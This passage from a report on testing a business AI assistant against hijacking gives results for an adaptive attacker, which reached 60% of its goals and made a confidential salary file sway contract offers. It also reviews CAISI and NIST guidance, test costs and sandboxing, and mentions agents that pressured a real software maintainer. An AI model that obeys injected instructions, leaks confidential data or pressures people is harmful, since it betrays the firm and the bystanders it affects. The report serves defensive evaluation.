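| Adaptive, after 200 tries | 36 of 60 (60%) |

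The rise from 8% to 25% comes from more tries, and the rise from 25% to 60% comes from learning from responses. The 95% interval for the 60% figure is wide, roughly 47% to 71%, because there are only 60 goals. None of the successes involves an unapproved payment above £1,000, so the deterministic control behaves as predicted.

For property C, the operator runs the same contractor negotiation 200 times with each of two salary files. Without an attacker, the average offers are £452 and £449, a gap that is within the noise. With the adaptive attacker, they are £452 and £431, which means the attacker has found a way to make the salary file affect the offers.

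Property D holds as worded, since every accepted change passed its 200 tasks. But over simulated three-month histories, the share of new tasks the assistant completes falls from 81% to 74%.

The live arm covers few attacks. If the firm gets 200 emails a day, a 5% share is 600 emails in 60 working days, of which perhaps 18 are malicious. Catching all 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of 15%, so a good result in this arm can't make up for a failure of property B elsewhere in the test. The live arm is meant to reveal problems nobody thought to simulate, though it may miss some that appear only at full scale, such as a manager too busy to read every approval request.

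Based on these results, the operator could launch with the payment gate, add a weekly limit for each supplier to stop split bills, and have a person check any new bank details. It should not claim that the screen misses under 1% of malicious messages.

### What official guidance asks for

Official bodies recommend many of these steps, but mostly as separate advice. Casper and Mindermann's report recommends that independent evaluators test agents in changing, realistic environments, and that developers continue adversarial testing as agents gain abilities. It also describes granting autonomy in stages and reviewing approval throughout an agent's use. Evaluators should document the system's version, the environment, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to the risk. The report describes research priorities and emerging practice rather than a test protocol.

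CAISI advises more specifically that hijacking tests should adapt to new systems, report results for individual tasks as well as overall, and repeat attacks. These points correspond to the adaptive arm, the separate scenarios and the effort curve.

The closed-loop arms have the least guidance. In early 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft about testing language models and said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international guide to evaluation, excludes adversarial testing and agent testing. It says many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agents' reliability, surrounding software and test environments raise further questions.

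NIST (2026) published another draft for comment in August. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method for building a customised assessment from several test events, with agents in its scope. The seven arms would fit that format well, but the operator would still have to choose the attacker, sample sizes and controls.

Two other NIST programmes each resemble one arm of the test. The first keeps its test data hidden from developers, as the fresh stream does. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will begin with models that process both images and text. The second, ARIA, examines how systems perform across varied real-world conditions. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* says it combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers.

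More researchers are also asking for usefulness and safety to be measured together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* treats them as joint objectives and leaves a full test against a live agent benchmark as the next step. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest basing release decisions on measures of both the outcome and the process, such as how many constraints an agent broke and how complete its records are.

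### Cost, bystanders and stronger attackers

The adaptive arm is the most expensive. With 60 goals and up to 200 tries each, it can require 12,000 runs of the agent, and the blind attacker needs the same number. At an assumed price of 20p a run, chosen only for illustration, both would cost £4,800, excluding the cost of building the simulator and checking the results. A small firm probably couldn't justify this for one assistant. The software's vendor could run the closed-loop arms once for all its customers, and each firm could then test its own logs and go live in stages. The firm should ask for the vendor's control results and the attacker's budget, because the vendor benefits from testing against a weak attacker.

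Adding human attackers would be valuable but would cost more. CAISI helped analyse a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They averaged about 600 attempts each, three times the number the example allows for each goal.

The closed-loop arms also need to be sealed off from the real internet. Without that isolation, agents can affect real people, as AISI found when agents put pressure on a real software maintainer. Attack texts that work in the simulator may also work on other firms' assistants, so the testers have to store them securely. During live operation, the operator shouldn't send test attacks to real suppliers or let the layer experiment with large payments. The operator can delay each small payment by a day so that a person has time to cancel it. The harm is harder to reverse when a confidential message reaches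 a stranger, so the assistant shouldn't send confidential messages without review during the trial.

The operator can repeat only the frozen and recorded arms exactly, so it should run the closed-loop arms with several random seeds and report the spread of results. Nobody can repeat the live arm, because the senders, the staff and the assistant's notes will have changed, but others can check the scoring from saved logs.

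A pass in the adaptive arm holds only for the attacker used. If the attacker had reached none of the 60 goals, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5% on that attacker's success rate, for goals of that kind, with 200 tries. The bound wouldn't cover someone with a better method, 10,000 tries or a copy of the screen to practise on. Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst possible. The operator can raise that lower bound by paying for stronger attackers, but no amount of spending makes it an upper bound. For harms the firm couldn't absorb, it needs a limit like the payment gate, which doesn't depend on how good the attacker is.
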